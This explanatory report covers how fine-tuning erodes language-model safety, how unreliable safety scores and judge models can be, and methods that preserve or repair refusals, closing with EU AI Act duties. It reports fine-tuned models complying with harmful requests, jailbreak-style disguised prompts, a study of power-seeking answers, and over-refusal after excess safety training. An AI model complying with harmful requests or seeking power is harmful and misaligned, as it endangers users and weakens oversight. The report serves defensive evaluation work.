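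Wang and colleagues score the risk of individual training examples. They calculate the change each example would make to the model's weights in one training step, then subtract how far that change moves the weights along the safety direction from how far it moves them along the danger direction. To test the score, they split 5,000 examples into five groups of 1,000, from riskiest to safest, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each group. They repeated this for three models, two datasets and two versions of the danger direction. In 10 of the 12 combinations, compliance with harmful requests fell from each group to the next.

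The gradient score from He and colleagues did this in one of six cases. For Qwen3-8B trained on Dolly, the group it ranked riskiest led to 3.5% compliance and the group it ranked safest led to 15.6%. This test was harder than the original, which looked only for the 100 most and least damaging examples. The team behind the rival score ran the comparison.

An ordinary model that rates the safety of text was surprisingly good at separating risky examples from safe ones. The average gap in harmful compliance between the groups it rated riskiest and safest was 43.8 points, compared with 49.9 for Wang and colleagues' score, though it put all five groups in the right order only once. Some of the damage from "harmless" public datasets may therefore come from examples that a standard safety filter would rate as doubtful.

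To use Wang and colleagues' score, a firm needs access to the weights, a set of harmful answers, and several trial training runs to find the two directions and a suitable starting point. It can do this work on a smaller model, since scores from Qwen3-8B also ranked the groups correctly for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions. The ranking could help the firm decide which examples to leave out. But the riskiest group led to 55.1% compliance with harmful requests in the 14-billion model and 28.9% in the 32-billion model, so the firm would still have to test its finished model to learn how often it complies.

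## How far safety scores of fine-tuned models can be trusted

A fine-tuned model's safety score, such as its refusal rate, depends on the test as well as the model. Fine-tuning can change the length, wording and format of a model's answers, and a test designed for ordinary chatbots may score them incorrectly.

### How a score is made

A tester first chooses a set of prompts, and this choice can reverse the conclusion. SORRY-Bench is a public set of 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories, from terrorism to unqualified medical advice. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on school maths and found that the fine-tuned model was less harmful than the original on SORRY-Bench but more harmful on 500 requests selected for plainly harmful intent. Khan and colleagues saw similar disagreement between tests across 100 models.

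A setting called temperature controls how random a model's answers are, and zero removes the randomness. At higher temperatures, a model that answers a request harmfully 5% of the time will still pass three tries in a row 86% of the time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found harmful answers at every temperature it tested, and warns that one to three samples per prompt can miss them. A temperature of zero makes a test more repeatable, but *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this changes the behaviour being tested.

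A limit on answer length can affect the original and fine-tuned models differently. In *Lost in Refusal*, 34% of the original Tiny Aya's Korean answers reached the limit, compared with 8% of the fine-tuned model's. Raising the limit barely changed the comparison between those two models. But for IBM's Granite 4.1, the judge flagged 14.4% of the original model's Korean answers under the higher limit, down from 19.2%.

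The last step is scoring. A simple refusal detector searches for phrases such as "I cannot", so it can miss a refusal that the fine-tuned model words differently. Punctuation can also affect the score, as when an apostrophe error inflated one model's result in a trial of repair methods. A judge model reads the whole answer, but its verdicts depend on its instructions. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, gave one judge model 12 versions of the instructions for the same task and had it score the same answers with each. The judge called between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's answers harmful, depending on the version. Requests involving copyright caused most of this variation. Zhang had no human labels to show which version was right, so the practical lesson is to use the same instructions before and after fine-tuning.

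### Variation between identical runs

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much safety scores vary when nothing important has changed. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Dolly and Alpaca, using five random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices in training) for each combination of model and dataset. They saved a copy of each model after each of five passes through the data and tested it on SORRY-Bench.

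When researchers tested the same model five times at a temperature of 0.7, the safety scores generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. Asked to insult Asian students, one fine-tuned Llama rebuked the user on one try and produced xenophobic abuse on another.

Retraining with a different seed added more variation. After four passes through Dolly, Llama complied with 73% of the harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another. This was the largest gap, and some of it came from randomness in the answers rather than in the training. Still, a firm that trained two versions once each and found them five points apart would have little reason to call one safer. The direction of the effect was more reliable, since harmful compliance rose substantially for both models on both datasets.

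Fraser and colleagues also checked whether the fine-tuning procedure itself caused the rise in harmful compliance. They trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions, and harmful compliance was much lower than after training on the datasets' answers. The content or format of the datasets' answers therefore seems to cause most of the rise. This supports the earlier suggestion that answers written by a safety-trained model are less harmful as training data.

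Hosted models are harder to assess. GPT-4o mini carried out fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning on either dataset, and the researchers suspect that OpenAI had added safety measures during training or use. A hosted model's score measures any such protections together with the weights. The test prompts also triggered a warning from OpenAI about political campaigning, and the researchers had to drop ten prompts. A firm planning to test a hosted model should clear its test prompts with the host first.

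### One-letter answers that a judge model called unsafe

Vishnubhotla and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council fine-tuned four models on each of five harmless datasets and tested them with 1,840 unsafe prompts from four test sets. They used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, to judge the answers. The table gives the percentage of answers it classified as harmful, using the version of each model that performed best on its task.

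| Model | Original | School maths | Science reasoning | One-letter science answers | True/false answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

Training on multiple-choice science questions taught the two Qwen models to answer with a single letter, and they often did so whatever the prompt. Llama Guard classified many of these meaningless replies as unsafe, which made the models appear to have become dangerous. Another model, trained on true/false questions, replied "FALSE" to a request for help destroying evidence of a murder, and the judge marked that as unsafe too.

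The error can also go the other way, as it may have with the one-word film-review model that Alssum and colleagues trained. For models with such a restricted format, Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest rewriting the safety questions to match the task. They also recommend measuring perplexity, which is high when a separate language model predicts the text poorly. A high value suggests that someone should read the answers before trusting the score.

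Harmfulness generally rose during the first one or two passes through the data and fell later, and both 8-billion-parameter models ended close to their starting levels. Fraser and colleagues, however, found that harmful compliance stayed high or kept rising. The results differ at least partly because the studies used different measures. Vishnubhotla and colleagues scored Llama-3.2-1B with both Llama Guard and the SORRY-Bench judge that Fraser's team had used. Between the first and fifth passes, the Llama Guard harmfulness score often fell while the SORRY-Bench compliance score rose.

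### Checking a judge model against human readers

*Lost in Refusal* tested whether people agree with a judge model about how fine-tuning changes a model's safety. The judge, Qwen3Guard, flagged 5.2% of Tiny Aya's Korean answers to 291 harmful requests before the model was fine-tuned on harmless data, and 17.9% afterward. The rise was about as large when the training data contained no Korean, so a firm can't limit its tests to the languages it trained on.

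The researchers first labelled 120 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. They measured their agreement with the judge using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.87 in English, 0.80 in Chinese, 0.60 in Korean and 0.49 in Swahili. Each figure is based on about 30 answers, and the Swahili labels came from English translations. Three other judge models did worse than Qwen3Guard in Korean.

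Three native Korean speakers from outside the team then read answers from one training run without knowing which model had written them. They found that unsafe answers rose by 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points, compared with the judge's 14.1, so the drift was real but the judge overstated it. One of the researchers had found no clear rise in earlier readings of smaller samples. For Granite, two of four readers found a rise.

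Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that a judge's biases cancel out in a before-and-after comparison as long as they stay the same. A correction described by Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, allows a check on this. Suppose the judge flags a share s of the truly unsafe answers and wrongly flags a share f of the safe ones. Then:

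flagged rate = f + (s − f) × true rate

true rate = (flagged rate − f) / (s − f)

If s is 90% and f is 3%, a flagged rate that rises from 4% to 9% corresponds to a true rate that rises from 1.1% to 6.9%. The true rise is about 5.7 points, slightly more than the 5 points measured. Error rates that are the same for both models can shrink the measured change but never enlarge it, so if the Korean readers were right, the judge's error rates must have differed between the two models.

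Other results from *Lost in Refusal* also suggest that the judge wrongly flags the fine-tuned model's answers more often. Of the answers that one reader considered safe, the judge flagged 3 of 148 from the original model as unsafe and 9 of 135 from the fine-tuned one. For Korean answers to harmless prompts, the share it flagged was 5.5 percentage points higher for the fine-tuned model. Nobody read those answers, so some may have been unsafe, but the judge was probably reacting partly to a change in style. A firm should therefore estimate the judge's error rates separately for each model.

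### Refusal, safety and professional standards

A model's refusal rate and safety score can change independently, because a model can answer a harmful request without writing anything harmful. After fine-tuning, Tiny Aya's refusal rate for harmful requests in English fell by 5.3 percentage points, with no detected change in the share of answers flagged as unsafe. When Fraser and colleagues asked for political insults to use on a relative, one model wrote a harmless remark about the economy and another wrote a list of abusive insults. The SORRY-Bench judge counted both responses as fulfilling the request.

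A general test may also miss failures that matter in a particular profession. Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* that a widely used general test accepts specialised financial advice if the model adds a disclaimer. Rules for investment firms can require much more, such as advice that suits the client and a balanced account of the risks. The researchers, most of them at the financial data company Bloomberg, found that general-purpose safety filters missed most of the financial risks on their list.

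*TRIDENT* (Hui, Dong and colleagues, 2025) presents a test built from professional codes of conduct in medicine, law and finance. Of the 19 models tested, strong general models could meet basic expectations, while specialised models often failed. The models also differed in other ways, so this does not show that specialisation caused the failures. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) offers a closer comparison, between Qwen3-8B and a medically fine-tuned version of it. The fine-tuned version did worse on every safety measure in the study, including the handling of contradictory information and fairness between demographic groups, but this is evidence from only one pair of models.

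### Whether a rise from 4% to 9% is real

Suppose a firm gives 500 harmful prompts to the original model and 500 to the fine-tuned one. Unsafe answers rise from 4% to 9%, a difference of 5 percentage points. The standard error measures how much that difference would typically vary with another random choice of prompts:

SE = √(0.04 × 0.96 / 500 + 0.09 × 0.91 / 500) ≈ 0.0155, or 1.55 points

95% interval ≈ 5 ± 1.96 × 1.55 ≈ 2 to 8 points

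The rise is unlikely to be due to chance, though its size is uncertain. If each test had used 100 prompts, the same percentages would have given a standard error of 3.47 points and an interval from about −2 to 12 points, which is compatible with no change.

This calculation treats the two tests as independent, as if each model had received its own random set of prompts. A firm would normally give both models the same prompts, and some prompts are more likely than others to draw an unsafe answer from either model. Miller recommends comparing the two answers to each prompt, which removes much of that shared variation. If b prompts change from safe to unsafe, c change from unsafe to safe, and n is the total, the standard error is approximately:

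SE = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

In the example with 500 prompts, the original model gives 20 unsafe answers and the fine-tuned model gives 45. If both answer the same 15 prompts unsafely, then only the fine-tuned model fails on 30 prompts (b) and only the original fails on 5 (c). The standard error falls to 1.16 percentage points, and the interval narrows to about 2.7 to 7.3 points. Without pairing, the firm would need about 890 prompts per test for the same precision. The gain in precision depends on how often the models fail on the same prompts, and it disappears if their failures are unrelated.

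Neither interval accounts for errors by the judge model or variation between training runs. The nine-point gap between seeds in Fraser's experiment is larger than the rise in this example.

### What a sound re-test contains

The firm should decide before training which behaviours matter and how large a rise in unsafe answers it would accept. It then needs to test the model with harmful requests, harmless requests that resemble them, and questions about its own field, written or checked by people who work in it. *ExpGuard* (2026) provides an expert-labelled test set for finance, health care and law that could be a starting point. The prompts should cover every language in which the firm serves customers, and include longer conversations if customers can have them with the model.

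A test with more prompts can detect smaller changes. By Kaplan's rule, the smallest change a test will detect 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors. In the unpaired example, that is about 4.3 points with 500 prompts and 9.7 with 100. Kaplan's test had only 35 harmful requests and could reliably detect only changes of 11 to 23 points. One model's refusal rate fell from 87.1% to 78.6% after training on correct medical advice, but this test was too small to show whether the drop was real.

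The original and fine-tuned models should answer the same prompts several times, with the same system prompt and the settings that customers will use. The firm should also compare two sets of answers from the original model, because any difference between them is noise. To check that the test can detect a real problem, Kaplan used models trained on harmful advice. A firm could more simply check whether the judge flags answers its experts have already marked as unsafe.

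If the model can reason before it answers, the firm should test it with reasoning on and off. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three-quarters of which was subtly harmful, and compared it with a copy trained on correct advice. On questions about whether it would seek more resources or power for itself, the two models were indistinguishable with reasoning on. With reasoning off, the share of acceptable answers was 30 points lower for the model trained on harmful advice. A firm that tests only with reasoning on and later turns it off to save money would be using a setting it had never tested.

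People who know the language and the subject should then read a sample of answers from both models without knowing which model wrote each one. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) ran such a check with clinicians, who agreed with the judge model on 88.8% of a sample of answers (kappa 0.73). The firm can also use its sample to estimate the judge's error rates and correct the score. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) applies the same correction to a pass mark. If the firm accepts at most 5% unsafe answers and its judge has the error rates used above, the judge should flag no more than 7.35% of answers, minus a margin for uncertainty in the score and the error rates.

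The result should include an interval as well as a percentage, even if the test finds no change. If the interval runs from −1 to 4 points, a rise of more than 4 points is unlikely, but the firm has not shown that safety stayed the same. The result applies only to the version tested, so the firm has to repeat the test each time it retrains the model, even on the same data.

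## Trials of methods that preserve or repair safety

A firm whose tests show a loss of safety can repair the model, put filters around it or start again with different data or settings. Seth and colleagues count more than thirty published methods, but there are few fair comparisons between them. They note that inventors typically test a method on their own fine-tuned model with their own judge.

### Choosing the training data

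The earliest point at which a firm can act is before training, by leaving out examples likely to cause harm. Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, turn this into a calculation. The firm supplies a large pool of possible training examples, a small sample of the task it cares about, and a reference set of prompts on which the model should keep behaving as before. The method first works out the best change to the weights, Δθ:

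maximise −g · Δθ, subject to ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ ≤ ρ and ‖Δθ‖ ≤ ε

Here g is the gradient of the loss on the firm's task, so −g · Δθ is roughly the improvement. F is the Fisher information matrix from the geometric argument, now calculated on the reference prompts, and the expression containing it estimates how much the model's answers to those prompts will change. The firm sets the drift budget, ρ, while ε limits the overall size of the change. When both limits apply, the solution is

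Δθ* ∝ −(F + αI)⁻¹ g

where I is the identity matrix and α is a positive number that makes the drift equal the budget. This shrinks the change most in the directions that affect the reference answers most. The program then picks examples whose combined effect comes closest to Δθ*, and the firm fine-tunes on them in the usual way.

In a trial on medical data, the researchers selected a quarter of 2,000 exam questions to fine-tune OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model. The reference set contained prompts from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, and from a test of social bias. The table gives the change from the original model in percentage points, averaged over three runs. Negative numbers mean worse results.

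| Selection method | Medical accuracy | Truthfulness | Bias test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +3.3 | −6.9 | −2.6 |
| Similar wording to the task | +3.9 | −8.3 | −0.4 |
| Similar gradients to the task | +2.1 | −6.2 | +1.4 |
| Varied gradients | +2.7 | −8.0 | −7.1 |
| SAFE-DRIFT | +1.5 | −3.8 | +0.7 |

Training with SAFE-DRIFT reduced truthfulness the least but also improved medical accuracy the least. The accuracy gain was 45% as large as with random selection and the truthfulness loss was 55% as large, so truthfulness fell slightly more for each point of accuracy gained (2.5 points against 2.1). Shorter training might have had much the same effect.

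Jung and colleagues explain that 77% of the candidate examples helped with the medical task partly through directions that also affect the reference answers. In a trial with emotional-support dialogues, only 8% of the candidates overlapped in this way, and the SAFE-DRIFT model improved more than the others on the maths and general-knowledge tests. The method therefore helps most when the task and the protected behaviour have little in common.

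None of the four main trials protected refusals of harmful requests. A firm could put such requests in its reference set, but that use of the method is untested. Jung and colleagues also warn that the calculation can underestimate drift in any behaviour the reference set leaves out.

### Mixing in safety examples

The simplest precaution during training is to add harmful requests, paired with refusals, to the firm's data. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's raw LLaMA-7B on 20,000 everyday instructions and added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples. Without the safety examples, 44 of 50 answers to malicious instructions were unsafe. Adding 500 to 1,000 of them, or roughly 2% to 5% of the data, made the answers substantially less harmful without lowering scores on standard tests.

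Adding too many safety examples made the model overcautious. With 2,000, it wrongly refused more than half of 50 safe prompts that resembled unsafe ones, such as a question about killing weeds. Models whose safety examples were phrased as questions ("How do I…?") complied more often with harmful instructions ("Write a guide to…") than models whose examples were phrased as instructions. A firm should therefore write its safety examples in the forms its customers use.

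LLaMA-7B had no safety training, so this experiment shows that a few hundred examples can add safety but does not test whether they can preserve it. In *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested mixing on four safety-trained models that they fine-tuned on medical research questions. In Llama-2-7B, mixing cut the share of answers that a classifier flagged as unsafe from 46.8% to 12.5%, but accuracy on the medical questions fell from 93.8% to 70.4%. The other three models lost between 10 and 21 points of accuracy.

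That conflicts with the earlier result, and the loss is surprisingly large for adding some refusals to a dataset of short medical answers. Peng and colleagues used mixing as a baseline for their own method and may not have tuned it as carefully.

### Protecting the first words

If safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of an answer, a firm could preserve its effect by limiting how much fine-tuning changes those tokens. Qi and colleagues designed a training objective that does this. For each position t in the answer, a separate setting, βₜ, controls how far the fine-tuned model's probabilities can move from the original model's. Strict settings for the first few tokens and loose ones afterwards protect the opening while the model learns the task. The researchers suggest the objective as an extra safeguard for hosted fine-tuning services, which control the training program.

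*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) protects particular tokens rather than positions. It compares the probabilities that a safety-trained Qwen2.5-7B and its raw version give to each token when answering harmful questions. It selects the 50 tokens with the largest differences and limits how much fine-tuning can change the model's confidence in them.

Either approach could interfere with some tasks. A model that sorts messages may answer with a single word, so strict limits on the first positions would restrict the answers the firm wants to teach. Limits on 50 refusal words would interfere less, unless the firm's own replies often begin with an apology.

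### Restricting the changes to the weights

Another group of methods allows fine-tuning to change the weights only in directions that should leave safety alone. The best known is Safe LoRA, by Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*. For each matrix, it starts from the difference between the safety-trained weights and the raw pretrained ones:

V = W(safety-trained) − W(raw)

C = V Vᵀ / ‖V‖

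Multiplying the LoRA update ΔW by C keeps it mostly in the directions that the developer's later training changed most and shrinks it elsewhere. For each layer, the program measures the similarity between ΔW and CΔW, and replaces ΔW with CΔW only if the similarity is below a threshold. A low similarity means that fine-tuning changed the layer in a different direction from the developer's training. The step is meant to constrain training, but it is applied once, after training has finished. It needs no data, and calculating C takes about 0.009 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds for an exact projection.

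After fine-tuning on harmless dialogue summaries, Llama-2-7B-Chat failed to refuse 9.7% of harmful requests. Safe LoRA reduced this to 3.9%, close to the original model's 3.0%, by changing about 11% of the layers, and the summaries were as good as before. With Llama-3-8B there was little to repair (7.3% before, 7.0% after), and the summary score fell by 1.4 points.

Safe LoRA's most striking result is for Alpaca, where it lowered the rate from 86.7% to 6.7%. But this rate counts every answer that lacks a refusal phrase, and many of those answers can't have been very harmful, because GPT-4 rated the fine-tuned model's harmfulness at an average of only 2.25 out of 5. Safe LoRA lowered that score to 1.09. Mixing in safety examples only brought the rate down to 80%, but Hsu and colleagues added only about 10 of them to some 50,000 training examples.

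V also mixes refusal with instruction-following, because the developer's later training taught the model both. Safe LoRA therefore protects the two together.

Peng and colleagues restrict the weight updates at every training step. They record the inputs, X, that reach a layer when the original model correctly refuses harmful prompts. They then remove any part of each update that would change the layer's output for those inputs, so the remaining update, ΔW, satisfies ΔW X ≈ 0. Because a layer's inputs can shift even if its own weights hardly change, they also penalize changes in the internal features linked to refusal.

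On the medical questions, this method cut Llama-2's unsafe answers from 46.8% to 7.2% and left accuracy slightly higher than ordinary fine-tuning did. Two of the other results suggest caution. Mistral-7B's accuracy was 90.7% with the method and 64.5% with ordinary fine-tuning, which suggests that the ordinary run had gone badly. And after Llama-2 learned to label film reviews with one-word answers, the classifier flagged 59.9% of its replies to harmful prompts as unsafe. Judge models are known to flag meaningless short replies, so some of the harm that the method appeared to remove may never have existed.

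### Repairing a finished model

A firm that has already fine-tuned a model, or downloaded a fine-tuned one, can edit the model's weights. SPECTRA, a two-step method by Chhabra and colleagues, strengthens the refusal direction, r, which they take from the original model.

1. Run harmful prompts through the fine-tuned model and find the few directions that account for most of a weight matrix's output. If Π is the projection onto those directions, then W̃ = ΠW is the part of the matrix most active on harmful prompts.
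2. Replace the matrix W with W′ = W + α r rᵀ W̃, where α sets the strength.

For an input x, the matrix used to produce the output h = Wx. It now produces

h′ = h + α (rᵀ Π h) r

The bracket is a number that measures how much refusal signal the output carries, counting only the directions typical of harmful prompts. It should be large for a harmful request and close to zero for an ordinary one. SPECTRA therefore amplifies a weak signal, which suits models whose refusal mechanism has survived fine-tuning but responds less. It has no effect on a request that produces no signal.

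The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that five published models carried out before and after the repair. The disguised requests contain text designed to get past refusals.

| Model | Requests in its own field | Plain general requests | Disguised general requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, medicine | 28.8 → 11.6 | 0 → 0 | 31 → 6 |
| Llama-2, law | 17.0 → 6.5 | 0 → 0 | 66 → 43 |
| Llama-2, finance | 8.5 → 7.1 | 0 → 0 | 62 → 47 |
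| Gemma-2, medicine | 20.0 → 5.4 | 1 → 0 | 36 → 0 |
| Gemma-2, finance | 71.8 → 7.0 | 21 → 0 | 66 → 1 |

The Llama-2 models already refused every plain request, so a firm that tested only plain requests would have found nothing to repair. The gain on requests in the model's own field matters more to a hospital or bank, and SPECTRA achieved it without data from that field. But the gain was very uneven, and the finance version of Llama-2 improved only from 12 harmful answers to 10 on a test of 142 prompts.

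Accuracy on medical questions did not change, and the legal and financial scores rose or fell by about 3 points or less. Gemma's finance model gained the most safety but also had the largest drop in performance, from 91% to 86% on a reading-comprehension test. Chhabra and colleagues chose α and the number of directions separately for each model. A firm would have to do the same, and should use separate prompts for tuning these settings and for the final test.

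### Filters around the model

Filters do not change the model. An input filter reads each request and blocks the ones it classifies as harmful, and an output filter does the same with the model's answers. The firm can add filters to a hosted or open-weight model and keep them when it retrains the model.

A filter's value depends on how rare harmful requests are. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and the model answers nine of those unsafely. An output filter that catches 80% of unsafe answers would let about two through, or more if it tends to miss the same cases as the model. If it also wrongly blocks 1% of answers to harmless requests, about 1,000 harmless requests will go unanswered.

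Few studies have measured how much filters add to the safety of a fine-tuned model. Seth and colleagues placed a filter around their credit-risk assistant but did not measure its effect separately. The Bloomberg researchers found that general-purpose filters missed most financial risks, which suggests that a firm needs a filter built for its own field. Filters are also poorly suited to catching omissions. If a medical assistant no longer tells someone with chest pain to call an ambulance, its answer may contain nothing that a filter for prohibited content would detect.

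### A trial in which no method helped

*Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) compared ordinary fine-tuning with three methods meant to preserve safety. It covered three small models, three fields (health care, law and finance), and both clean and deliberately corrupted data, with three runs of each combination, for a total of 216 runs. The test was 200 harmful requests, and any answer without a refusal phrase counted as compliance.

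TinyLlama refused nothing even before fine-tuning, so the useful evidence comes from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. Ordinary fine-tuning raised their rate of compliance with harmful requests by 3.3 percentage points on average, and none of the three methods reduced it.

The first method trained the fine-tuned model to prefer better answers over worse ones. It had practically no effect (−0.1 points) because the model did not learn the preference. The training loss stayed at about 0.693 (ln 2), the value for a model that can't distinguish the preferred answer from the rejected one.

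The second method, replay, mixed conversations from a public Anthropic dataset into the firm's data. It raised the harmful-compliance rate by an average of 9.6 percentage points. Most of the replayed answers were helpful replies rather than refusals, so the data meant to preserve safety probably taught the models to comply. Training the original Gemma on such answers alone raised its rate from 1.5% to 24.5%.

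The replay runs for law and finance also used more than four times as much domain data as the ordinary runs, which could explain part of the rise in those fields. Extra data can't explain the worst result, a 44.7-point rise for Gemma after training on clean health-care data, because those replay runs used the same 9,502 medical examples as the ordinary runs. Results also varied widely between runs. Three Gemma models trained with replay on the same clean finance data complied with 2.0%, 15.0% and 69.5% of the requests.

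The third method trained a separate LoRA addition on the Anthropic data and added it to the domain one at half strength. The correct sum is

ΔW = B₁A₁ + ½ B₂A₂

where B₁A₁ comes from the domain data and B₂A₂ from the safety data. This raised harmful compliance by 1.3 points and cost Gemma 3.8 points on TruthfulQA. An earlier version of the program had combined the factors first, as (B₁ + ½B₂)(A₁ + ½A₂). Multiplied out, that gives the safety part only a quarter of its strength and adds two mixed terms, B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, that neither training run had produced. With this version the rise was 9.1 points.

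A scoring error had an even larger effect. The first version of the paper reported that Llama-3.2-1B's safety collapsed after legal training, with the model failing to refuse 70.2% of harmful requests. The scoring program had missed refusals such as "I can’t" because it searched for a straight apostrophe and the model wrote a curly one. After Paramkusham corrected this, the rate was 10.2%, compared with 8.5% for the original model.

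This study, by one researcher, tested models with 1.1 to 2.6 billion parameters and scored them by keywords. It does not contradict Bianchi and colleagues, whose safety examples were mostly refusals, and it did not test SAFE-DRIFT, Safe LoRA or SPECTRA. It shows that a method intended to protect safety can make a model worse if it uses the wrong data or has an error in one line of arithmetic. The SafeTune comparisons, which used larger models, lend some support, since several methods that act during training barely improved on ordinary fine-tuning.

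### What hosts and vendors do

Customers of a hosted service rely partly on the host's checks, such as Microsoft's data screening and tests of finished models. Fraser and colleagues suspect that OpenAI also has protections. Such checks catch general harms, but a host has no particular reason to test whether a lending assistant discriminates. A screen for harmful content might also reject a firm's safety examples, because each one contains a harmful request. The firm should therefore ask the host before uploading them.

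A firm that runs an open-weight model itself has no host to run safety checks, but it can pay for more safety training. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) is a vendor's account of such work on Nvidia's open Nemotron models. Scale trained Nemotron 3.5 Lightning on a mixture of dangerous, borderline and harmless prompts. The model's risk score on 500 dangerous prompts fell from 25.8 to 20.8 (lower is better), with no increase in refusals of harmless requests. Further training lowered the risk score to 15.3, but the over-refusal score on 500 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones rose from 8.0% to 12.5%.

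Those figures are for the model with reasoning on. With reasoning off, hardening lowered the risk score from 56.4 to 38.1, which was still higher than the untreated model's score with reasoning on.

Scale trained a second model, Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, to decline requests to sort or rank people by traits such as guessed religion or national origin. The model declined 8% of these requests before training and 59% afterwards, while completing 99.8% of lawful versions of the same tasks. The training took 27 GPU-hours and cost about $186.

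Scale sells this kind of work and built both the training data and the tests, so a buyer should ask for results on independent tests. The account also concerns general models, and a firm that fine-tunes a hardened model on its own data could lose some of the added safety, as it could lose the safety the developer built in.

### Comparing the costs

The methods differ most in the access they require and the work they involve.

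| Method | What the firm needs | Extra work | Effect on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-DRIFT | Weights, task sample, reference set | Gradients for every candidate example | Less than half the medical gain of random selection |
| Safety examples | Control of the training data | Writing and checking several hundred examples | From no loss to a loss of 23 points |
| Safe LoRA | Raw and safety-trained weights | Seconds of computing | Between +1.4 and −1.4 points on harmless summaries |
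| Peng and colleagues' constraints | Weights and internal activations | Training a feature detector on about 100 million tokens | No loss on medical questions |
| SPECTRA | Original and fine-tuned weights, harmful prompts | No training, but tuning for each model | No change in medicine, up to about 3 points elsewhere |
| Filters | Control of requests and answers | Running a classifier on every request | Some good answers blocked |

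Computing is seldom the main expense, because the staff time needed to test the resulting model costs far more. Seth and colleagues describe repairs to a finished model that take seconds, while methods that repeat the fine-tuning take hours. A repair also has to be the right strength. When they applied one such patch to their clinical assistant at full strength, its refusal rate fell from 57.5% to 13.5%, although the patch was meant to raise it.

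Strengthening a model's refusal of harmful requests can also make it refuse harmless ones, which a safety score alone does not measure. Chhabra and colleagues, who invented SPECTRA, compared it with five other ways of strengthening refusal, using 1,000 ordinary instructions and the same five models. The share of instructions refused rose by an average of 0.2 percentage points with SPECTRA and by 7.5 to 94.0 points with the others. The instructions did not resemble harmful requests, so a model treated with SPECTRA may refuse more often in a pharmacy or a fraud department, where legitimate requests can resemble harmful ones.

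Most of these methods require access to the model's weights, so customers of hosted services can use only safety examples, filters and whatever the host provides. A firm with an open-weight model can try the other methods too, although Safe LoRA also needs the raw pretrained version, which some developers do not release.

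## What regulators require of a firm that modifies a model

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules for firms that modify AI, with separate rules for models and systems. A model is the trained network, and a system is the finished product that contains it, such as a chatbot or a tool that ranks loan applicants.

Most of the Act's duties fall on the provider, the party that develops a model or system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A bank that fine-tunes an open-weight model and builds a loan tool with it has changed a model and created a system, so it has to work out separately whether it is the provider of each.

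### Duties for the model

The Act's rules for models apply to general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Their providers must write technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the model, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

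Fine-tuning can produce a new model under the Act, but the law firm Orrick points out in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that the Act does not specify who is then responsible for it. In guidelines that July, the European Commission (2025) took the view that a firm becomes the provider of a modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

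The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the European Commission says it will base its enforcement on them. It expects firms that fine-tune models to become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

### The one-third test in numbers

A common approximation for the computing power used in training is

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes. Running the model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating the gradients takes about four more.

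Take a model with 70 billion parameters that its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens, and a firm that fully fine-tunes it on 150 million tokens, or roughly 110 million English words:

Original training: 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

One-third threshold: 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations

Fine-tuning: 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (150 × 10⁶) = 6.3 × 10¹⁹ operations

The firm's training used about 1/33,000 of the computing power set as the threshold. N is the same in both calculations, so it cancels out. The firm would cross the threshold only if it trained on more than a third as many tokens as the developer did, which here means more than 5 trillion tokens, counting each pass through the data. LoRA uses somewhat less computing power for the same data because it doesn't calculate gradients for the frozen weights.

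If a firm does not know how much computing power the developer used and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold. For a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²².

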